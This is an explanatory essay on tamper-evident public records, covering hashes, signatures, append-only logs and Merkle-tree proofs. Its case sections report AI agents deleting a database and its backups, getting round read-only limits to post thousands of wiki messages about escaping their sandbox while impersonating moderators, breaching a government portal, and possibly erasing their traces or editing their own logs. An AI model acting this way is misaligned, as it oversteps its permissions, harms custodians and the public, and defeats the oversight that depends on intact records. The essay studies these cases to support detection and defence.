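# Keeping public records tamper-evident against AI systems that could rewrite digital archives

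## What tamper evidence is and what a capable AI changes

A public record is tamper-evident if people can tell afterwards that someone has changed it. Anyone can break the wax seal on a letter, for example, but the recipient will see that it was broken. Most public documents, datasets and logs are now computer files, and a careful edit to a file leaves no visible trace. The body that holds a record (its custodian, such as a statistical agency or an archive) can normally edit it at will. Engineers and archivists have built substitutes for the seal, including append-only logs, independent copies and trusted timestamps. These substitutes now have to work even when an AI agent makes the change. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that reads files, runs commands and carries out long tasks with little supervision.

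### Altered, deleted or never entered

The US unemployment rate, for example, is based on a monthly survey of households. The Census Bureau interviews a sample of them for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the result. A suspicious reader could ask whether someone has altered or deleted a figure, or whether a figure never entered the series.

Figures in the series change. In February 1990 the Bureau reported a rate of 5.3 percent for the previous month, and in March 1996 it revised the figure to 5.4. Both values are in *ALFRED*, an archive of superseded economic data that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs separately from the Bureau. The revision was innocent, as most are, since agencies correct their estimates when they get better information. But a reader who has only today's file cannot tell that the figure was once 5.3, and the St. Louis Fed's *Archival FRED* warns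 that earlier versions may no longer be available from the original sources.

The series also has no unemployment rate for October 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the shutdown suspended the survey and nobody collected the October answers later. The Bureau's web tables show a dash and a footnote explaining why. Its plain text files show only the dash, so anyone who downloads only those cannot tell whether the Bureau withdrew the figure or never had one. The gap came a few months after President Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, following a disappointing jobs report. Fortune (2025) quoted McEntarfer as saying of the gap, "No conspiracy here, folks." Her statement is better evidence than the footnote, because she had no obvious reason to cover for the people who had dismissed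 her.

Four terms distinguish these cases. A record has *integrity* if its content is the same as when the custodian recorded it, *availability* if people can still access it, and *truth* if what it states is correct. A set of records has *completeness* if every event that should have been recorded in it was. Deletion can affect more than one of these properties. Removing a row from a table damages the table's integrity, and a check on the whole table will catch it. Removing the entire file leaves nothing to check unless somebody kept a list of the files that should exist.

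No tamper-evident record guarantees that its contents are true, though truth is the property people most often expect from one. The Bureau's November 2025 estimate rests on a response rate of 64.0 percent, the lowest in the series, and a change in the unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with 0.21 in September. A perfect copy of the November figure is just as uncertain as the original. The same limit applies to systems designed to be tamper-evident. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out an internet standard for public logs of signed statements. They state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, and that issuers can register some of their statements and withhold others. Checking whether the statements are true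 and the log is complete therefore requires evidence from outside the log.

### Evidence of a change and prevention of one

Tamper-*proof* would mean that nobody can make the change at all. Writers use the two terms loosely. *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), a guide by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its British counterpart, recommends "tamper-proof" ledgers but describes them as "impossible to alter without a record of the alteration", which is tamper evidence. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for storing the documents that AI agents consult, uses the terms more strictly. It lists preventing tampering by an authorised writer as out of scope and instead offers cryptographic evidence of the tampering.

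Systems settle for evidence of tampering, rather than preventing all changes, partly because records sometimes need revision. Somebody has to be able to revise the unemployment rate, and an account that can enter an honest revision can also enter a dishonest one. An honest revision can be distinguished by the custodian's announcement of the change and the reason for it. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced and explained that on March 6 it would revise all its January household estimates in the database without reissuing the January news release. A reader who later finds that the two disagree can look up why. But such notices depend on the custodian's goodwill. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) reports that an altered federal health dataset had an empty change log.

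### Hashes and signatures

Most of the safeguards rest on the hash, a short fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file. Brownworth, in *Live Blockchain Demo*, calls it a fingerprint of digital data: the same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter changes the hash completely. The function SHA-224, for instance, gives these results for a sentence without and with its full stop:

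| Input | Hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | 730e109bd7a8a32b1cb9d9a09aa2325d2430587ddbc0c38bad911525 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | 619cba8e8e05826e9b8c519c0a5c68f4fb653e8a3d8aa04bb2c8cd4c |

Each hash is 224 binary digits long, and the full stop flips 111 of them. Two strings picked at random would differ in 112 on average, so the second hash bears no visible relation to the first. Changing 5.3 to 5.4 in a table of a million figures would have the same effect. To alter the table and keep its hash, someone would have to find a different table that produces the same 224 digits. By trial and error, that takes around 2²²⁴ attempts, far more than any computer could make. The CS 161 textbook chapter *Cryptographic Hashes* names SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-224) and SHA-3 as the two families in common use that experts believe are secure,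 although an older function, SHA-1, has already been broken.

A reader computes a file's hash when the file first appears, saves the hash, and years later computes the hash of whatever file the custodian then offers. If the two hashes match, the file is the same. If they differ, the file has changed, but the hashes don't show what changed, how much or why, so an honest revision looks the same as a forgery. To learn more, the reader needs an old copy.

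Suppose the agency posts the hash on its own website, next to the file. Anyone who can edit both can change the figure and replace the old hash with a new one, and later readers who run the check will still get a match. The hash will catch accidental damage, such as a failing disk or a broken download, but not this kind of tampering. It may even do harm, because a successful check reassures people. A hash can reveal deliberate changes if it is kept somewhere the editor cannot alter, such as in a printed newspaper or on another institution's server.

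A digital signature gives partial protection against tampering. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The signer computes the signature from the secret key and the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. An intruder who alters the file can replace the hash beside it but cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. The custodian can, and so can a thief who has the key. Transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, a guide from a community that promotes public logs, gives the example of a phone maker whose key is stolen. The thief signs a malicious update and sends it to one targeted user, whose phone accepts it, and nobody else ever sees that it existed.

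Signatures can also help a reader show that a custodian has changed a record. If the reader kept the signed version from 1990 and the custodian now offers a different signed version, the reader has two conflicting files with valid signatures, and the custodian cannot dismiss the old one as the reader's invention. But this works only if a reader kept the file, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is right to doubt that organisations gain much public trust from signing their own records alone.

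### Three adversaries

A safeguard's value depends on who is trying to get around it. The familiar adversary is an outsider who breaks in. They may control the server for a while, but they usually lack the signing key and have no authority to explain away an odd change.

A custodian that edits its own holdings is harder to catch, since it has the passwords, the keys and the change log, and can call the edit a correction. Designers of logging systems for AI agents have begun to describe this adversary. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating harm done by groups of agents, includes a "colluding recorder" who controls part of the logging machinery and can omit, reorder or fabricate entries. *ContextNest*'s threat model includes a "history rewriter", who changes a document and then its recorded author, date and version number. Organisations mostly guard against their own staff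 through separation of duties, so that no single person can both make a change and approve it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security observes that internal record systems rely heavily on this arrangement, and counts that reliance among the reasons they do little for the public.

The third adversary is an AI agent with a custodian's access. Sometimes the custodian grants this access for a chore such as reformatting files, and sometimes the agent obtains it itself. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent at the company PocketOS that found an access key during a routine task and used it to delete the company's main database and its backups. An outsider can also work through an agent. The attacker in *HANSARD* plants instructions in material that the agent will read and never touches the underlying systems. The distinction between intruder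 and insider then matters much less, because the intruder can use the agent's permissions. Separation of duties also becomes weaker, because it assumes that two people would have to conspire, whereas one agent with the credentials for both roles can act alone.

### What AI adds

Speed is the best documented of the things a capable AI adds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted about that many files in that time in September 2026. Both cases were described as conspicuous accidents. They are good evidence of how much an agent can reach and how fast, but no evidence that an agent would try to hide an edit. Still, a safeguard that relies on someone noticing an intrusion in progress has very little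 time to work.

A forger who changes one figure in a report also needs to change the summary, the press release and the later reports that cite it. This tedious work used to give some protection, but language models can now write fluent replacements with little effort. The published evidence is more general than this claim. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that AI has sped up the production of content and that altered content is hard to spot because originals rarely persist. Readers who judge a document by whether it sounds right and agrees with related documents therefore now have less to go on.

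An AI system that is good at finding software flaws threatens the independence of copies. If three archives run the same software, a system that found one serious flaw in it might be able to alter all three in the same way. The copies would still agree, so a careful reader who compared them would be reassured.

An AI agent's activity logs may also be open to editing. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log their activity in a simple file, which is less protected than an ordinary operating system's logs and can be overwritten by malicious tools. For this reason, the first requirement in *HANSARD* is that recording happen outside the agents' influence.

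None of this changes how a hash works. A skillful forgery changes the hash just as a clumsy one does, and an agent that works at 466 files a second still cannot edit a string printed in last year's newspaper. What matters is which records the agent can reach. On November 4, 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who had asked it to renumber some pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude got the files back only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. At PocketOS, the agent could reach the backups, and they were lost along with the database.

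The threat model in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' logs, specifies which entries an attacker could falsify without detection. Suppose the machine keeping a log publishes a hash of it at regular intervals on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and an attacker takes over the machine at time *t*. Entries covered by the last published hash stay protected, since altering them would produce a mismatch. Entries written between that hash and *t* are exposed unless another copy exists elsewhere. If the interval is an hour, at most an hour of earlier history is at risk. Nothing the machine writes after *t* can be trusted, because the attacker can enter falsehoods that no later hash will reveal.

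### Who must stay honest, and who must look

A hash printed in a newspaper reveals tampering only if someone checks the file against it. Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* says such a log makes it impossible for a malicious insider to cover their tracks. That claim is too strong unless someone checks the log, and the same page says people often put everything in a log and do nothing more.

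The *Claimant Model*, a document that accompanies the widely used log software Trillian, offers a way to check a design for this gap. The claimant makes a claim, the believer acts on it, the verifier can test it, and the arbiter can do something about it if it is false. One party may fill several roles. The believer often acts before anyone has tested the claim, which is tolerable if, in the words of a companion Trillian document, any claim an honest believer relies on is "eventually verified by an honest Verifier". A claim with several parts needs a verifier for each part.

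Safeguards differ in who must stay honest and who must check the record for a change to be noticed. If an agency posts a hash on its own website, the agency must stay honest, and checks by others won't help if it doesn't. With the archive in St. Louis, the staff must keep the old figures intact and a researcher must take the trouble to compare them with the Bureau's. That comparison reaches back only as far as the archive's sources. The archive opened in 2006, according to The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?*, so its figure for 1990 must come from an earlier record. The archive can test whether the Bureau's table has been altered, but not whether anything is missing from it. For October 2025, the people who could contradict the Bureau are the Census interviewers and the households that were due a call that month.

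## Cases of silent alteration by people and by AI agents

### Relabelled columns in federal health data

In early 2025, US health datasets began to disappear from government websites, as *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* (Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, 2025) describes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took down 203 databases between January 21 and February 11, according to *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025). A removed dataset leaves a dead link, so its users find out the next time they need it. Janet Freilich, a law professor, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine, then asked whether the datasets still online had changed.

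*Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Freilich and Kesselheim checked federal health datasets for undeclared edits. They started with the public dataset catalogues of the CDC, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and picked out every entry with a modification date between January 20 and March 25, 2025. They dropped duplicates and files that the agencies refresh at least monthly, which left 232 datasets. For each one they found a copy from before January 20, usually in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public collection of web pages captured on many dates. They marked every difference in wording with a word processor's comparison tool and judged by hand which differences mattered. Then they read each dataset's public change log to see whether the agency had declared the edit.

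They classed 114 of the 232 datasets, or 49 percent, as substantially altered. In 106 of those, someone had changed the word "gender" to "sex". Only 15 of the 114 carried any notice of the change, according to the passage of the study that Mather (2025) reproduces in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*. (Dolan gives 25 but also calls it less than one in seven, which fits only 15.) In 89 datasets, the edits changed column headings or categories, which define the dataset's contents. In the other 25, they changed descriptions or tags. A few changes did not involve the word "gender". In four datasets, for instance, "social determinants of health" became "non-medical factors".

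Freilich and Kesselheim's first example is a Veterans Affairs dataset on health-care use in 2021, which had not been modified since its publication in 2022. On March 5, 2025, "gender" was changed to "sex" in a column heading, the title and the description. The modification date on the page changed too, so an attentive reader could have noticed that there had been an edit. But the change log was still empty on May 1, and a reader could learn what had changed only from the archived copy. The researchers therefore caught the edit within about eight weeks, and the public could read about it in *The Lancet* after four months.

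The changes appeared on the agencies' own pages, so whoever made them had a custodian's access. The agencies have not explained the changes. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that staff may have been complying with a presidential directive against "gender ideology", and the timing is consistent with that.

Some of the edits may have been improvements. The Journalist's Resource reports that in a quarter of the altered datasets the new word made the labels more consistent, because the old version had used both "gender" and "sex" for the same data. In other datasets the new label could be wrong. The same person can answer a question about gender and a question about sex differently, and renaming a column does not change which question people answered. If the proportion of women in such a series later shifts, an analyst cannot tell whether the population changed, the question changed or somebody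 relabelled old answers. A one-line note in the log would have removed this ambiguity. Agencies logged 15 of the changes, which suggests that they were able to write such notes but mostly did not.

The researchers compared the words in the 232 datasets but not the numbers, a large gap that they acknowledge. The study therefore does not show whether the numbers were altered. Many other datasets had no archived copy, so the sample may not represent federal data as a whole. The archives also go back only a few years, so the researchers could not count agencies' earlier silent edits. The pace of changes rose during the nine weeks studied, with 4 percent of them made in late January and 72 percent in March, but the study does not show how this compares with an ordinary year.

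The study is also limited by its sample, which included only datasets with a recent modification date in the agency's own catalogue. The agency controls that date, so the study could find only alterations that the agency's system had marked as modifications. This was good enough for the edits of early 2025, because the people making them apparently did not try to hide them, but the method would work poorly against someone who did.

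### An archive that altered its own copies

Freilich and Kesselheim could trust their comparison because the Internet Archive is independent of the agencies. But an archive, like the agencies, can edit the records it holds. In February 2026, English Wikipedia editors found that the operator of another archive had done so.

Archive.today stores copies of web pages and has no connection with the Internet Archive. Wikipedia's editors link to such copies so that readers can still check a source after the original page is gone. By early 2026 they had linked to archive.today about 695,000 times. Mitchsavl (2026) reports the case in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article in *The Signpost*, the newspaper Wikipedia's volunteers write about the project.

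In January 2026, during a quarrel unrelated to its holdings, the archive started using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion on February 7 about whether to keep linking to the site, and many were reluctant to stop. On February 18, evidence emerged that the archive's operator had altered some of the stored pages, replacing an alias the operator used with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later the editors decided to stop using the site, remove existing links and eventually block new ones.

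One editor had posted archived copies of the altered pages in the discussion, so the evidence did not depend on what archive.today displayed afterwards. The delay between tampering and discovery is unknown because Mitchsavl gives no date for the alterations. The archive was under unusual scrutiny at the time. More than 200 editors took part in the discussion, and the substituted name belonged to the person at the centre of the dispute. Far fewer people would have looked at a changed name in a stored page that nobody was arguing about.

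The main objection to dropping the site was that many sources survive only there. If archive.today holds the only copy of a page, removing the link leaves a statement in Wikipedia that no reader can check. Some editors proposed copying the stored pages to Wikipedia's own platform, without the site's scripts. That would protect the pages from later edits by the operator but preserve any alterations the operator had already made. The lack of another copy is a good reason to keep a page available, but it also leaves nothing to compare the page with to detect such alterations.

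Another editor, VampaVampa, argued that a single incident in odd circumstances was weak evidence about the rest of the collection. Mitchsavl answered that the operator already had a history of malicious practices. A few days earlier, in reply to a different editor, Mitchsavl had warned that an operator who would alter pages over a personal dispute might use an automated tool to alter large parts of the archive. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is very hard to rule out because there are no second copies to compare against, which is also why the archive is valuable. The French Wikipedia also blocked the site, but an administrator declined to block it across all Wikimedia projects because too many wikis used it for one community to decide.

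### Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents made the changes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running the agents internally in both cases. In the first, they wrote thousands of posts on an old public website, and the full story came out because the website kept its history.

The site was DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report of September 4, 2026 by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, OpenAI had given the agents a timed exercise in looking up facts online. The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they found a way to write and used the wiki to exchange answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed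 ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they left about 18,000 posts under some 3,700 names they had given themselves.

The agents' first successful post dates from May 24. A human moderator noticed the new pages on June 2 and removed them as spam, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, but had no reason to suspect what was behind them. From June 16 the agents made around 13,000 edits in a week. They noticed that the administrator was deleting their pages and made backup copies that were meant to last longer. Some impersonated the site's moderators, which matters for anyone who relies on a record of who wrote what.

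Von Arx and her colleagues used the wiki's edit history and its log of visitors' IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), both of which are public. The wiki software keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, even after an administrator deletes the page, so the researchers could rebuild most of what the agents had written. A few pages fell below the limit and are lost. Addresses that the researchers associate with OpenAI first appear in the log on June 21, and 33 appear on June 26. The agents' edits stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a brief return at the start of July.

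The researchers infer that OpenAI found the message board and shut the activity down. The visitor log alone would be circumstantial evidence, since a visit does not show what the visitor understood. Reuters reporting quoted by Willison strengthens the inference. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the researchers published and had kept it quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, which is a narrower point, and later confirmed that the agents were its own.

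The researchers' report came 103 days after the first post and 75 days after the first visit from an OpenAI-related address. Between the first post and the report, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in outside researchers to examine that attack, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, but set the terms itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and that the investigators had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. The final reports of August 26 do not explicitly mention the wiki. Outside reviewers can vouch only for the period and systems that the custodian lets them examine, and here the wiki activity had peaked weeks before the attack.

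Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls this a cover-up and argues that the law should require companies to disclose such events. He also quotes Von Arx's view that the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. Her claim is hard to test, and her own report treats the two groups of agents as probably distinct. But the case for mandatory disclosure doesn't depend on her claim, because outsiders could see only what the agents had posted. OpenAI holds the text in which the agents reasoned about their tasks, which would be the best evidence of their motives.

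The wiki recorded this alteration as it happened, so in one sense it was not silent. Anyone could have read the history in June, but no one who knew what to look for was reading it. The researchers began searching the internet for other traces of AI agents only after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Erased traces in the Australian case

Some of the evidence from the second incident is gone. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The portal held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance, including private information, though the agent did not access individuals' medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and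 Greig, 2026) reports that the government learned of the breach almost three months later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September, and OpenAI apologised for its slow response.

The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours finding out how much an outsider could reconstruct from public material alone. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) published the results on October 1 in *Rogue Agents Investigation*. They used web archive captures, public reports from a service that scans web links, and DSE wiki posts that Von Arx and her colleagues had preserved. From these they traced activity between March and September. The agents had looked up health and trade statistics, entered websites that organisations were still testing, and searched for files not meant for the public. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens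 of prominent websites*, reports that the agents targeted 55 sites, including those of the CDC and the FBI.

Majid and colleagues also found that some of the agents' tactics had left records "erased or inaccessible". News reports stated this more strongly. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), an AFP article, opens by saying that the agents tried to erase traces of their activity, but later reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether this was deliberate.

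The examples in the AFP article are private accounts with an outside web service, which kept the agents' searches out of public view, and temporary mailboxes, one of which was set to delete itself. These left gaps in the agents' trail on other companies' systems, but they are not evidence that an agent went into a government server and deleted its logs. Someone might choose such tools to hide their activity or simply because they needed a mailbox for a short time. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, told the Financial Times that deliberate concealment was possible, while OpenAI described most of the activity it had reviewed as routine research. No outside expert had confirmed Asymmetric's findings when Smalley wrote on the day of publication.

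OpenAI had acknowledged in late August that its models sometimes tried and failed to erase or modify their own activity logs in internal tests. This makes a deliberate cover-up in the Australian case easier to believe, but it does not establish what those agents were doing.

Whatever the motive, the gap in the record makes it harder to establish what did not happen, which a government needs to do if it wants to reassure its citizens. Majid and colleagues could not rule out, from public information alone, that the agents had reached sensitive data. The systems they describe returned data that was, as far as they knew, already public, and for some of their other findings they saw attempts but no sign of success. The government's own server logs may hold the answer, but outsiders would have to take its word for what they show.

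### The cases that nobody noticed

In none of these cases did an AI silently rewrite a public archive at scale. As far as anyone has reported, people made the edits to the health datasets and to archive.today's stored pages. The OpenAI agents added posts to a wiki and read data they should not have reached, and the published findings from Australia do not show that they changed any official statistic. The agents did show both abilities such an attack would need, since they got into government systems without permission and could make thousands of edits to a public site in a week. These incidents do not show whether an agent would combine the two, or for what purpose.

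The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because cases become known only when somebody notices them. The weeks after the wiki report give some idea of how much had gone unnoticed. Within a few hours of its release, independent German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing other sites where AI agents had posted. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for similar fingerprints. By September 9, people had identified 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026). The traces had been on public pages, and people found them once they knew what to search for.

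Those agents were also easy to recognise because they posted in bulk, used odd names and said they came from OpenAI. A search for these signs would miss an agent that used an employee's account to change one figure in a table. To find that edit, someone would need an earlier copy of the table and a reason to compare the numbers. Even Freilich and Kesselheim, who had earlier copies of 232 datasets, compared only the words.

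## How an append-only log reveals a changed or missing entry

To find the edits in the federal health datasets, Freilich and Kesselheim needed an earlier copy of every dataset they checked. An outsider needs much less to check an append-only log, in which the custodian adds entries at the end and never changes or removes one. Hashes link the entries, so a reader who saved one short hash last year can use it to check everything the log held at the time.

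### A chain of four records

The simplest log of this kind is a hash chain. Suppose a statistical agency logs four monthly figures, x0, x1, x2 and x3 (engineers count from zero). It hashes the first record to get C0. It then joins C0 to the second record, hashes the two together to get C1, and continues in the same way. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces end to end, the chain is:

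- C0 = H(x0)
- C1 = H(C0 ‖ x1)
- C2 = H(C1 ‖ x2)
- C3 = H(C2 ‖ x3)

Suppose someone changes the second record, x1, from 4.2 to 4.1. This changes C1. Since C1 is part of the input to C2, C2 changes too, and so does C3. A reader who saved C3 before the edit can recompute the chain from the current records, get a different result and know that something has changed. Deleting x1 would also change the final hash, because x2 would then follow C0 instead of C1.

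But the agency can recompute the chain as well. It has the records and the formula is public, so it can change x1, calculate new values for C1, C2 and C3, and publish a chain in which every link is correct. A reader who sees only the new chain cannot tell it from an honest one. Recomputing is also fast. Crosby and Wallach's more elaborate log (*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2009) could add 38,000 entries a second on one processor core, not counting signatures. At that rate, rebuilding a million entries takes less than half a minute. An AI agent with the agency's access could make these changes as easily as an employee.

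Readers can detect the forged chain only by comparing it with an earlier hash that the forger cannot change. Any of C1, C2 and C3 would work if one of them saved it before the edit, but C0 would not, because it covers only the first record.

Hash chains also take more work to check as they grow. To confirm an old record against the latest hash, a reader has to work through every entry added after that record. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a chain of 80 million entries, this takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes, which is more than most people would download to check one figure.

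### Building a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree makes the check cheap by hashing entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until a single hash is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact rules for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Their document, also known as RFC 9162, uses one formula for the entries at the bottom of the tree (its leaves) and another for the hashes above them:

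- Leaf hash: h0 = H(0x00 ‖ x0)
- Inner hash: h01 = H(0x01 ‖ h0 ‖ h1)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one, and the digits in each label show which entries the hash covers. For the agency's four records, the log operator first calculates the leaf hashes h0, h1, h2 and h3. It combines them into h01 and h23, and combines those two into the top hash:

- h0123 = H(0x01 ‖ h01 ‖ h23)

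Changing entry x1 changes its hash h1, then h01, then the top hash h0123. It does not change h23, because that branch does not contain x1. The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result as the log's tree head.

The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. Laurie and colleagues split any list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, so seven entries divide into four and three, and the three divide into two and one. The shape of the tree therefore depends only on the number of entries. Once a block of four or eight on the left is full, later additions never change its hash, so the agency's h0123 will still be in the tree when the log has a million entries.

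The extra byte at the start of each formula ensures that a leaf hash and an inner hash never have the same input, which stops anyone from passing off part of the tree as an entry. Without it, h01 would be the hash of h0 and h1 joined together. Someone could present that joined string as a document, and its leaf hash would be h01. They could do the same with h2 and h3. A list of these two meaningless documents would then have the same top hash as the list of four real records, so the top hash would no longer identify a single list. Dowling, Günther and colleagues describe this in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* as gluing part of a tree into a leaf.

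### Checking that an entry is in the log

Suppose the log has grown to eight entries:

```
                  h01234567
                /           \
          h0123               h4567
         /     \             /     \
      h01       h23       h45       h67
     /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7
```

A reader has a copy of the third record, x2, and the current tree head, and wants to know whether the log contains exactly this record. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: h3, h01 and h4567. The reader then calculates:

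1. h2 = H(0x00 ‖ x2), from the reader's own copy
2. h23 = H(0x01 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)
3. h0123 = H(0x01 ‖ h01 ‖ h23)
4. h01234567 = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

If the last value equals the top hash that the operator signed, x2 is in the log. The reader doesn't need to see the other seven records. The record's position determines the order in which the reader joins the hashes. Two is 010 in binary. Working through the digits from right to left, the reader puts their own hash on the left for each 0 and on the right for each 1.

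Each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 960 bytes, less than a page of plain text. Doubling the log adds one more hash.

Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on 80 million messages, made by repeating a trace of four million from their department's servers 20 times. Their proofs averaged 3,100 bytes. That is more than the minimum, partly because each hash in their design carries 20 bytes of labels for searching, but far smaller than the 800 megabytes a chain would need. The messages took up 14.0 gigabytes and the tree added another 13.6. That is about 170 bytes per entry, which would hardly matter for a log of reports or datasets.

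An inclusion proof ties a record to only one tree head, and the operator could have altered the log before signing that head. The reader also needs to know that today's head agrees with last year's.

### Checking that nothing earlier has changed

A consistency proof connects two heads. Laurie and colleagues work through an example in which a reader saved the head when the log had three entries and the log now has seven. The old and new top hashes are:

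- Old: h012 = H(0x01 ‖ h01 ‖ h2)
- New: h0123456 = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h456)

The operator sends four hashes: h2, h3, h01 and h456. The reader first joins h01 and h2 and checks that the result is the old top hash. Then the reader starts again from the same h01 and h2 and builds up to the new one:

1. h23 = H(0x01 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)
2. h0123 = H(0x01 ‖ h01 ‖ h23)
3. h0123456 = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h456)

If both results match the signed heads, the seven-entry log begins with the three old entries, unchanged and in the same order. Both calculations use h01 and h2, which together cover all three old entries. The other two hashes cover only the entries the agency has added since.

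A reader who saved the four-entry head needs a shorter proof, containing only h456, because the saved hash, h0123, is itself part of the new tree. The proof from six entries to seven has three hashes. For a log of n entries, a proof has at most ⌈log₂(n)⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 31 for a billion entries. After a successful check, the reader can replace the old head with the new one, so an outsider who has followed a log for twenty years still needs to store only one head.

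### Why an altered log has no valid proof

Suppose the agency changes x1 after the reader has saved the three-entry head. It rebuilds the tree and signs a new seven-entry head. The new tree contains a different h1 and therefore a different h01. When the reader asks for a consistency proof, the agency has to choose which value to send for h01.

If the agency sends the new h01, the reader's first calculation will not give the saved head. If it sends the original h01, the first calculation works, but the second gives a different top hash from the one the agency has just signed. Changing the other hashes in the proof does not help, because both calculations would succeed only if the agency had two different inputs with the same hash. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and nobody can find one for a sound hash function.

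Dowling and colleagues prove this for logs of any size. They show that if a dishonest operator produces two lists of entries, a head for each and a valid consistency proof between the heads, but the older list is not the beginning of the newer one, then a hash collision can be extracted with a little extra calculation. Faking a consistency proof is therefore about as hard as finding a collision. The result covers edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order, and a more capable AI system is no better at defeating this check unless it is better at finding collisions.

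The theorem assumes that the lists exist and match their heads. A consistency proof contains only hashes, so it would still succeed if the agency had lost x1 but kept the original h1. To discover the loss, someone has to ask for the entry or download the whole log and recalculate its hashes.

### What the proofs take for granted

Detecting a changed or missing entry depends on the log's hash function. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, which has since been broken, so a custodian that keeps a log for decades has to plan to replace its hash function.

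Detection depends equally on someone having kept an old tree head. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that otherwise an operator could recalculate the whole tree around a tampered record undetected. The four-record chain has the same weakness. Saving the signed head as well as the hash helps, because two signed heads that no consistency proof can connect are evidence against the operator, as two conflicting signed files would be.

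Readers also have to run the checks. An operator could alter a record and leave all the hashes unchanged, and anyone who read the record without asking for an inclusion proof would accept it. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one honest auditor regularly demands proofs. Checking every head is safest, but they argue that even if auditors check only a random selection, an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught.

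An operator who tampers rarely is much more likely to escape random checks than one who tampers often. Suppose an auditor checks one head in ten, chosen at random, and each act of tampering would show up in only one head. An operator who tampers fifty times has about a 0.5 percent chance of escaping notice, compared with 90 percent for one who changes a single figure. Only entries added since the last head the auditor kept are exposed; older entries stay protected however many heads the auditor skips. One altered number in a public record can matter more than fifty altered log messages, so auditors have good reason to keep the gaps between checks short. They also need to compare heads with each other, because a dishonest operator can show different histories to different people.

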